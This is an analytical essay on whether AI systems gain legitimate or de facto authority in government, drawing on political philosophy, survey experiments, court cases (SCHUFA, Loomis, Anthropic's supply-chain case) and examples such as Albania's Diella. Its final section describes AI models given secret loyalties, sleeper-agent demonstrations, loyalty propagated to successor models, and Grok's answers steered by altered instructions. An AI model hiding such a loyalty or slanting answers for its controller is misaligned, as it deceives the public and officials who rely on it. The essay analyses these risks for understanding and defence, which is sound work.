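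An AI system could nevertheless acquire authority on any of Weber's grounds. A government could give it an office, as Albania did when it named an AI system a minister. Custom could also give it authority, since by the fifth year the councillors adopt the system's draft partly because they adopted the last four. A reputation for superhuman judgement is most like charisma. Weber thought that charismatic leaders lose their followers if their successes stop. People who obey an AI system because of its extraordinary successes could stop obeying it in the same way, unless law or custom had by then given them another reason to obey.

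### Results, participation and fair treatment

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people's say in a decision, mainly through elections, while output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that defenders of the European Union (EU) used the idea of output legitimacy to answer the charge that voters had too little control over the EU. They could point to achievements such as the common market. Later writers added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedure between input and output.

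In Scharpf's scheme, the claim that AI knows better is a promise of better output. Whether that promise could make up for a loss of input depends on why people want a say. Engel and two colleagues tested this in a laboratory. Participants earned money from a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay for more influence over which organisations received the money. When the influence on offer was greater, they paid more for it and evaded less tax.

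Most participants also believed, correctly, that other people would choose organisations they themselves found acceptable. The researchers concluded that participants wanted a say mainly so that they could send the money where they wanted, which makes the result weaker support for input legitimacy than it first appeared. If so, people might give up their say to a system that reliably gave them what they wanted. Giving everyone what they want would be much harder with the bypass, because residents want opposite things.

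In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler studied Chicago residents' dealings with the police and courts. He found that their willingness to accept decisions and obey the law depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities had treated them fairly, and not just on whether they got what they wanted. Fair treatment included a chance to give their side and signs that officials were neutral and respectful.

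People may value fair procedures for two main reasons: the procedures catch mistakes, or they show respect for the people involved. If people value them only for catching mistakes, we should expect people to care less about them when an AI system makes few mistakes.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this with 1,919 American job seekers. Each made eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), who made the decision, and what applicants could do about it.

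| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 points |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to review the decision | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| The employer explains the decision | 12.8 points |
| Independent auditors check for bias | 6.8 points |

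People valued the right to a review about as much when a system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%. But cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% increased their support for the system about as much as putting a human in charge, so a large enough advantage in accuracy might compensate for having no human decision-maker.

These choices were about imaginary employers, and a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, while a taxpayer can't choose another tax authority. People may also have doubted that a review would work well at a company that made so many mistakes. The study found that people were more willing to apply to employers that used AI (3.24 on a five-point scale) than to call such hiring legitimate (2.85). Some people submit to a system they consider illegitimate because they need the job, so a system can have de facto authority (people obey it in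 practice) without much legitimacy.

### From knowing better to having the right to decide

The philosopher David Estlund set out the normative argument for rule by those who know best, or "epistocracy", in *Democratic Authority* (2008). It has three steps, which apply to AI with small changes:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on who made them.
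2. Some people, or AI systems, know better than others which decisions these are.
3. Those who know better should therefore have authority over everyone else.

Estlund is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third. He replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to decide what he eats.

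In Estlund's view, authority over people needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept, but reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are. They may also suspect that a group of experts has unidentified biases, which could do more harm than its knowledge does good. This suspicion is especially reasonable when the expert is an AI that a private company can alter. Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, and because everyone can accept it as a fair procedure.

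Joseph Raz's "service conception" explains how knowledge could give someone authority. In his account, a person has legitimate authority over you if following their instructions would help you act on the reasons you already have better than deciding for yourself would. For example, a driver who wants to avoid killing anyone will probably do better by obeying speed limits than by judging the safe speed for each road themselves. Raz thought such instructions should replace the driver's own reasoning. He called this pre-emption, and Zagzebski applied the same idea to beliefs.

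Raz's test is hard for an AI system to pass for a whole budget. If the system's budgets serve the residents better than the councillors' own attempts, the councillors seem to have good reason to treat its drafts as binding. But the authority has to act on the reasons of the people it governs, and an AI system may act on different ones. Engel and his colleagues asked four language models whether to sacrifice one person to save five, then told them to reason from either consequences or duties. Gemini followed the instructions readily, but Llama's answers hardly changed. So a council can't assume that a system will apply the town's values when told to.

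Raz later added that people must be able to know that an authority meets the test. After four accurate winters, residents could know this about the system's forecasts of snow-clearing costs, but not about its views on the library. Raz also accepted that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding correctly, as in choosing whom to marry. Residents might reasonably think the same about what kind of town they want. So Raz's account could support giving an AI system authority over particular technical questions, but it gives much less support for letting the system govern.

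Estlund's objection also has limits. He describes a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders passengers to help the injured. The passengers would be wrong to refuse, even though they never agreed to obey her. By the same reasoning, residents might have a duty to follow an AI system directing an evacuation during a flood. A claim to know better is therefore most convincing in an emergency, when people have the least time to check it.

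In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan makes an argument that is harder for Estlund to answer. He claims that incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others, not that the wise have a right to rule. If the councillors write bad budgets while a much better adviser is available, residents can fairly complain. This is a good argument for using the adviser, but it does not give the adviser's supplier any right to decide, since residents could just as well demand a good system that they control themselves.

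### Algocracy and the duty to explain

John Danaher applied Estlund's framework to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit the decisions people can make. He thinks legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can take part in and understand. The threat is that algorithms may produce better decisions by methods nobody can follow, forcing society to choose between good results and procedures people can understand.

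Danaher considers two responses. People could resist such systems, but they would lose the benefits. Or they could try to accommodate them, for example by having humans review the results. He doubts that either would solve the problem. A reviewer who can't follow a system's reasoning has little basis for overruling it, particularly if its record is better than hers.

Engel accepts the objection that human officials are also hard to understand, since nobody can inspect their brains, but points out that people have thousands of years of experience dealing with other people and have had very little time to develop similar habits for language models. For example, voters can often guess why a mayor whose brother works in construction favours a new bypass.

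*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) is about computer systems that people use to exercise power over others, by shaping what they may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify such power. The right people must also exercise it in the right way. Otherwise it threatens people's freedom, their equality with one another and their ability to govern themselves together.

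Lazar's clearest example is from the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments wanted phone apps that could trace infected people's contacts, but the apps worked properly only with a system that Apple and Google had designed. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. They may have struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but Lazar objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made that choice. A reputation for better judgement does not answer his objection, because it concerns only the quality of the decision.

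Exercising power in the right way includes giving people a chance to understand and contest decisions. In a related essay, Lazar argues that those in power owe explanations to the whole political community, not just to the people a decision affects. Without explanations, citizens can't tell whether the right people are in charge or whether they are following the rules. The clerk who says that the council decided to close the library has not given such an explanation. A chatbot could easily write a more persuasive answer, but residents would also need to know what instructions its supplier had given it.

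### How citizens judge AI in government

Citizens may not share the philosophers' standards. In an early experiment in April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel each judged one of three ways of setting the EU budget: politicians decided alone, an AI system decided alone, or politicians chose from the system's suggestions. AI alone scored lowest on participation, fairness and results, although the researchers had expected people to think it would produce better results than politicians. For achieving the EU's goals, it averaged 3.15 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.37 for politicians.

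The mixed arrangement, which is the one in the town, did much better. People thought it gave citizens less of a say than politicians alone did, but rated the two about equally for fairness and results. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so opinions of what AI can achieve may have changed.

Later research also found a preference for AI as an adviser. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* found that British respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. Support also depends on the type of decision. According to the Digital Democracy Centre's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector*, a third of Danes would let AI decide on the spot whether they could have a building permit, but only a fifth would use it for a diagnosis.

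An AI system can have a lot of power even if it has fewer votes than the people combined. If a council has nine members with one vote each and gives an AI system three votes, a quarter of the total, the system needs only four councillors on its side to win, while councillors who oppose it need seven. If every councillor voted by tossing a coin, the system's side would win about 75% of the time, tie 16% and lose 9%.

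People also have more confidence in the results of government AI than in its procedure. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey across its member countries. About 43% of people were confident that AI would help government agencies tailor services to individual needs, and 42% that it would cut costs. Only 35% were confident that agencies would use it fairly, and 34% that they would be open about using it. The survey listed six benefits, and 35% of people had no confidence in any of them. Output legitimacy is therefore AI's best claim to public acceptance, though most people aren't yet confident in the results either.

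Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people respond to hearing that AI works well. They gave 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of the state handling taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions human officials did the work, and in others AI did it with clear benefits. The AI versions raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also increased the feeling of losing control, from 4.14 to about 4.50 on a seven-point scale.

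Other participants read about the same benefits along with one of three risks: the state could no longer manage without AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them. Trust fell below its level for human officials, and the feeling of losing control rose to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early benefits lead governments to use more AI until people notice what they have given up.

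The experiment can't show that AI itself raised trust, because no one read about human officials who had become equally efficient. No one read about human officials whose decisions were impossible to challenge, either. People might have reacted to such officials much as they did to AI.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 746 Americans took part in three processes for dividing a budget between AI safety priorities. In one, they told a single AI system what they wanted and it wrote the budget. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents. In the third, they joined the agents' discussion themselves. Average satisfaction was 6.1 out of 10 with the single system, 6.9 with an agent and 7.6 with taking part directly. Participants also rated the single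 system as the least fair.

An AI system wrote the final budget in all three processes, but people were more satisfied when they argued for themselves or had someone argue for them. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to make AI-assisted government acceptable. It also means that whoever controls the AI could offer people a lively discussion and still control the system that writes the result.

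AI could even offer a kind of input legitimacy if people came to believe that it could tell what they wanted better than an election could. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a computer interviews a single voter and then works out who should govern the country. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) use the story when discussing real systems that summarise what large groups think. They argue that no single "will of the people" exists for a machine to discover, because any summary depends on choices about how to ask and how to combine the answers. Such summaries can help people understand one another, but Revel and Pénigaud think making them binding would be dangerous.

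### When people lose or results disappoint

Legitimacy is tested when people don't get what they want. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on losers' consent in which 181 Americans voted on three proposals about work, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Every participant then learned that each decision had gone against them.

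Before seeing the result, some participants explored a display of other people's positions, with recordings of them describing their experiences. Among participants who had not been interviewed themselves, this raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect. The display did not change participants' views on the proposals. Other participants had first spent about 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. They felt more heard, but the display raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that they had become more invested in the result. One interviewee took winning as a sign that "they must have listened", but did not expect to feel heard after losing.

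The experiment presented each outcome as a majority vote, so it shows how AI can help losers accept a vote, not whether they would accept a decision made by AI. Fulay and colleagues also invented the majorities. To make the results believable, they showed supporters of the higher wage a selection of people who mostly opposed it, and showed opponents the reverse. Trust still rose, so someone with worse motives could use the same method to win consent for a decision that most people had rejected.

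People who accept a system only for its results have little reason to keep accepting it when the results are bad. An elected council that misjudges the cost of a new school still has the right to set next year's budget because voters gave it that right, but an AI system that makes the same mistake loses the only reason people had to listen to it. Sometimes even good results aren't enough. A resident who didn't want a wood cut down for a road can agree that the system forecast the traffic perfectly and still ask who gave it the right to make that choice.

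But Engel points out that a government's perceived legitimacy can differ widely from its performance, because the public may never hear about its successes or failures and governments work to shape what people think of them.

An AI system may not need legitimacy of its own. The people in these experiments mostly objected to AI as a ruler and were much more willing to accept it as an adviser to officials they had elected. If the council passes the system's draft unchanged every year, the system is effectively making the decision with the authority voters gave the council.

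## How AI advice becomes binding in government and law

The councillors could reject the system's draft budget at any meeting, so the system has authority over the budget only because they never do. They may think it has better judgment than they do. Rejecting the draft may also have become more trouble than passing it, which would keep even councillors who think poorly of the system from voting against it.

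### The cost of overriding

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine two workplaces that use the same AI system to assign work. In one, staff can question the system's suggestions and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the suggestions take effect by default and employees must justify any change. The system has more influence in the second workplace, where employees may have to follow it even if they distrust it.

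An agency that has paid for an AI system and wants consistent decisions may ask officials to write down their reasons for departing from the system's advice. This can start as a sensible precaution. An official who follows the advice writes nothing, and if it turns out to be wrong, she can say that she took the recommended course. If she overrides it and is wrong, the file contains the right answer and her reasons for rejecting it. In the Post Office Horizon and Robodebt scandals, members of the public similarly had to prove a computer wrong.

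A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the official will bear blame *b* for a mistake she made by following the system and a larger blame *B* for one she made by overriding it, and that writing the justification costs her *c*. If she cares only about these costs, and thinks the system is wrong with probability *p*, she will override it when:

*p* > (*B* + *c*) / (*B* + *b*)

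If she would be blamed equally for either mistake and overriding requires no paperwork, she overrides the system whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overriding the system brings four times the blame of wrongly following it (*B* = 4, *b* = 1), she has to be more than 80% sure that it is wrong. Adding paperwork that is half as burdensome as the blame for wrongly following the system (*c* = 0.5) raises this threshold to 90%. If the paperwork is as burdensome as that blame, she never overrides the system, even when she is certain that it is wrong.

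Real officials also want to get the answer right, which makes them more willing to override the AI. But the calculation shows how someone can defer without believing the system is superior. With a threshold of 80%, the doctor in the earlier example would have signed even in the cases where she could be 68% sure the AI was wrong.

Overriding is also one way an organisation finds a system's mistakes. If a bank turns down everyone with a low credit score, it never learns which of them would have repaid. When officials override less, they find fewer errors, the system's record looks cleaner, and the next override is harder to justify. People who could do the work without the system also get out of practice or leave, until officials can do little except approve its advice. This loss of skill is plausible but would take years, much longer than any of the experiments on AI advice lasted.

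Governments can still abandon a particular system quickly. In the summer of 2025, the British government's own chatbot, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users, but by October the government was winding it down, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*. One reason was that many departments could now use Microsoft's chatbot for free, so they changed supplier rather than going back to working without a chatbot.

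### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case of this kind in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), commonly known as SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but said that the exact factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

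Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. If SCHUFA's account were accepted, this right would have done little for OQ. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

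The court rejected that account. It held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. An agency may still produce such scores if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises them. The safeguards include the right to contest the decision and to have a human intervene.

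The judgment comes close to a legal definition of de facto authority, because its test is what determines the outcome rather than who formally makes the decision. How heavily a lender must rely on a score is less clear, a question that Mondaq, a legal commentary site, raised after the ruling. A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score is covered, but one that approves a third of them might not be. The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a bank whose staff carefully review each low score and agree with it will have the same rate as one whose staff never look.

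The town's council clearly draws strongly on its system, but Article 22 would not help the residents much because it only protects people from automated decisions about them as individuals. It could apply if an AI system recommended ending one resident's housing support, but probably not if the system drafted a budget that ended the programme for everyone.

### When a judge must give other reasons

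The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a person with groups of other offenders. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales.

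The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The sentences added up to eleven years, six of them in confinement. Loomis appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. He could check the report's 21 answers about his record, but not how the program weighed them.

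The Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep using the scores, with limits. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain scores must also carry written warnings, for example that the method is secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

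Requiring independent reasons is a good response to the burden of overriding a score, because a judge who follows a high score must then write an explanation too. In the calculation above, equal paperwork would lower the threshold from 90% to 80%. The difference in blame would remain, because a murder by someone released despite a high score is likely to become widely known, while nobody can find out that a person in prison would have been harmless. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes risk assessments as a potential solution to judges' anxiety about predicting who will reoffend.

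Someone who has seen a score can also easily find independent reasons that support it. The trial judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted that the judge had given the scores little or no weight. This may be true, but even the judge could not check it. Participants in Krügel's experiment on moral advice underestimated how much a chatbot had influenced them.

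A pattern across many cases would be better evidence than one judge's account. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. A rate of only 1% could mean that staff had stopped checking the scores. But judges could also agree with COMPAS because a long criminal record affects both the score and the sentence. A court system could test whether the scores change sentences by withholding them in a random sample of cases.

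### The AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that humans can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. High-risk uses include credit scoring, decisions about public benefits and helping judges apply the law.

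These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety rules cover.

Even then, awareness may not change much. A benefits officer who knows about automation bias but has forty files to finish by Friday still saves time by agreeing with the system. Article 14 ensures that she can override it, but usually she could do that already. The Act also requires organisations to give human overseers the necessary training, authority and support, which may help her more. Neither rule is likely to cover the town's system, since drafting a budget is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

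### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister to handle public procurement and reduce corruption in it. Diella had previously been an assistant on the government's online portal and, according to NDTV, had helped issue 36,600 digital documents. NDTV also noted that the government gave no details of human oversight and did not address the risk that someone could manipulate the system.

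Albania's National Agency for Information Society develops and hosts Diella, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. An interviewee in Public Finance's *Machinery of government* said one motive for the project was to focus on areas where "we actually want to remove human discretion". This is a reasonable aim in procurement, where officials can use their discretion to take bribes. But somebody still has to choose the criteria for a tender and write the system's instructions, so those people would have the discretion instead.

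Diella's legal position was weak from the start. A decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. Two weeks after the announcement, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* described the system as "not really part of the government". Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella.

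The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. According to its announcement, printed in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The court also found that, whatever words the decrees used, there was no actual office-holder whose appointment it could review. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported that no new ministry had been created either. The decrees remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), and the government has kept Diella partly because it does not legally hold office.

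By then the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) had already called the system a smokescreen for an embezzlement scheme. The allegations against the agency show that a system's reputation for incorruptibility means little if the people who run it may be corrupt, though they do not show that anyone tampered with Diella's answers.

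Rama has since described Diella more modestly. In a September 2026 speech at the United Nations, he called it an AI "instrument" for making public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

### Plans and practice in other governments

The United Arab Emirates has announced more ambitious plans. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the government intended to use AI to help write new laws and to suggest changes to existing ones. In June, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies.

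An advisory member has no vote, and the government it advises also controls it. The plan for lawmaking could have more effect, even if people approve every change, because an official who reviews a list of suggested amendments may never think about the laws that are not on it. AI can also enter lawmaking without a national plan. Schneier and Sanders report in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* that a Brazilian city councillor passed the first AI-written law in 2023, without asking anyone's permission to draft it that way.

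Kazakhstan has gone further in formal terms. In October 2025, its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which owns large stakes in the country's oil, uranium and railway companies, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. One vote changes the result only when the other directors are almost evenly divided. Schneier and Sanders point out that new leaders struggle to impose their will on a civil service but can easily change an AI model's instructions. Similarly, a human director might refuse to approve a bad deal, but if SKAI refused, the state that owns the fund could have it altered.

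AI had no official title in Sweden, but Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he quite often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. But asking for a second opinion is not the same as deferring to it, and Kristersson could also compare answers from two rival companies' chatbots.

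Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, seems to use chatbots more heavily. AlgorithmWatch quotes him as saying that he often spends one or two hours a day using them to structure his thoughts. He says he asks for more ideas, thinks about them and tries again, usually four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that the technology secretary had put to ChatGPT, but the government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Without the prompts and answers, outsiders can't tell whether a minister is deferring to a chatbot's answers or challenging them.

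### Deference or political cover

Politicians can use AI's reputation for impartiality to defend decisions that they still control. Observers can distinguish this from deference when the AI gives an answer the politician doesn't like, because a politician who defers to the AI will accept the answer rather than ask again or quietly drop the subject.

Chatbots can make it easy to get a welcome answer. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests using the kind of requests officials might write. In one example, the chatbot named a different policy as best supported by the evidence depending on whether the text was for a Social Democratic or a Christian Democratic politician. This did not happen in every test, but when it does, a minister may receive seemingly neutral support for a view they already held.

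Officials who seem to defer to AI may follow only part of its advice. In April 2025, the Trump administration announced tariffs that matched a formula several chatbots gave when people asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch says the connection is impossible to prove, but if officials did copy the formula, they ignored the chatbots' warnings that it was very simplistic and risky.

| Case | Formal power of the AI | Who controls the AI | What the evidence best supports |
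|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA's credit scores | None | A private agency | De facto authority over most refusals |
| COMPAS in Loomis's case | None | A private company | Influence of unknown size |
| Diella | None, according to the court | The Albanian government | Political cover |
| UAE cabinet system | Advice only | The UAE government | An announcement, with unknown effects |
| SKAI | One vote on a board | The fund and the Kazakh state | Probably cover |
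| Kristersson's chatbots | None | OpenAI and Mistral | Ordinary consultation |

None of the four political cases clearly shows a leader deferring to AI. Diella is the best example of leaders using AI as cover for their own decisions, and SKAI is probably another, because in both cases the government could overrule or change the system whenever it wanted. The strongest evidence that advice can become binding comes from German lending, where a credit score can settle a decision in practice. Banks may have good reasons to rely on these scores, so the lending case doesn't show that people overestimate them.

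Using AI as cover for human decisions could still concentrate power if people believed the AI was making them. If Albanians had believed that an incorruptible machine was awarding contracts, they might have accepted awards that they would have questioned from a human minister. The government would have benefited from their deference without having to defer to the machine. In Albania, opposition politicians went to court and journalists reported on the agency behind the system. An unnamed program that sorts benefit claims would be harder to challenge in these ways, because few people would know it was there.

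## How control of a trusted system becomes power

The fourth premise is that a controller can steer an AI system's answers without losing the deference of the people who rely on it. Changing the answers is easy. Every supplier already shapes what its system produces, if only to make it polite and useful, and the same methods can make it serve the supplier. Doing this without anybody noticing is harder, and so is keeping people's trust once they have noticed.

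### The levers

The most basic way to control a model is through training, which adjusts the numbers inside it (its weights) over many examples. If the town's supplier rewarded its model during training for drafts that outsource services, the finished model would tend to propose outsourcing, even without a written instruction to do so. Training takes money and skill, so this kind of control belongs mostly to the companies that build models.

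Standing instructions, the text a model receives before each conversation, are much easier to change, and users usually can't see them. The town manager could add a line that describes road repairs as urgent, and the next draft would probably spend more on roads. She could delete the line just as quickly, but anyone who obtained the text before then could read it.

Many systems also search a set of documents before they answer. Someone who chooses the documents can change the system's conclusions while keeping every sentence accurate, for example by including the road contractor's reports and leaving out the library's visitor survey. This can be very effective, since the physicians in Chanda's study gave up right answers much more often when a cited source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

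The other two levers don't change the system's answers. One is selective access, where a controller gives some people a better system than it gives others. The supplier might sell its full version to the mayor's office and a weaker one to the opposition councillors, who would then struggle to find the flaws in the mayor's budget. Forethought worries about an extreme version, in which executives or officials keep the most capable systems for themselves, citing security or productivity.

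A controller can also threaten to withdraw the system. After five years of using it, a council may employ nobody who can draw up a budget, so the supplier could win concessions on matters the system doesn't handle by hinting that it might end the service. Because this power comes from dependence, it would remain even if the councillors stopped thinking highly of the system.

Control of an AI system may be split among different people. One company might train the model, another might adapt it for local government, and the town manager might write the standing instructions. Any of them could influence the budget, but they could also obstruct one another. A manager who wanted more money for roads would have trouble getting it if the first company had trained the model to cut spending.

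### Secret loyalties

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes a more serious use of training, which is to give a system a secret loyalty. Such a system appears to put the law and the public good first but advances the interests of one person or a small group. A system that advises on budgets, for example, might give impartial advice for years on everything except its supplier's contract.

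Officials or foreign adversaries might try to create such systems, but Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the greatest danger. At present, a chief executive who wanted to build one would need engineers, any of whom could refuse or call a journalist. If the executive had replaced the engineers with obedient AI systems, he or she could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could build it into their successors without any other human knowing, until systems with the same loyalty were running parts of the army.

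Forethought's April 2025 report cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to conceal their purpose until an opportunity arose. These demonstrations show that a model can have hidden behaviour, but not that any company has put a political loyalty into a product. The report also says that the risk depends on AI being much more capable than it was at the time.

Steering a trusted adviser requires much less of the system than carrying out a plan or deceiving a military inspector. It only has to favour its supplier slightly on a handful of questions, which ordinary training or a hidden instruction could achieve today.

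### Owners and governments that have shaped answers

The best-known cases involve Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, people who asked Grok about baseball or sinus treatments also got claims that South Africa was committing a "white genocide", as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). xAI said somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without permission. Three months earlier, users had found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for adding it.

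In July 2025, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a contentious question. xAI said nobody had told it to do this. According to the company, the model had no opinion to give when people asked what it thought, so it looked up what xAI or Musk might have said. If this is true, the owner's views shaped Grok's answers without anyone deliberately steering it.

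Users discovered all of this quickly, partly because Grok replies to people in public on Musk's social network, X. This is good evidence that clumsy steering of a public chatbot fails, but weaker evidence about careful steering, because a slant nobody has noticed would not be on the list.

Governments can shape an AI system's answers by regulating the company that offers it. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that incites people to subvert the state. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular abroad in January 2025, reporters found that it would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

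In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out. The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules because it covers only government purchases. But a company may not want to train one model for officials and another for everyone else, so the government's preferences could reach the public too.

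A slightly slanted answer is harder to notice than a refusal. Someone who asks about Tiananmen Square and gets no answer knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but someone who asks which tax is fairest and gets a smooth, slanted answer has no such warning.

### A court ruling on a supplier's influence

In September 2026, an American appeals court accepted that a supplier's influence over its own model can be a security risk. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the US Department of War from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused, and in March the department excluded Claude from its supply chain. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court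 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that a department memo had cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's weights and guardrails. After an Anthropic executive questioned how a contractor had used Claude in a military operation abroad, the department also wondered whether the company might disable its software.

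Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny reports that the court did not think this settled the matter, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department could not keep using old ones forever. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas had already suggested setting the kill switch aside at a hearing in May, since the department would still be worried that the model was unpredictable. A customer can therefore depend on what a supplier puts into the next version even if the supplier has no access to the customer's computers.

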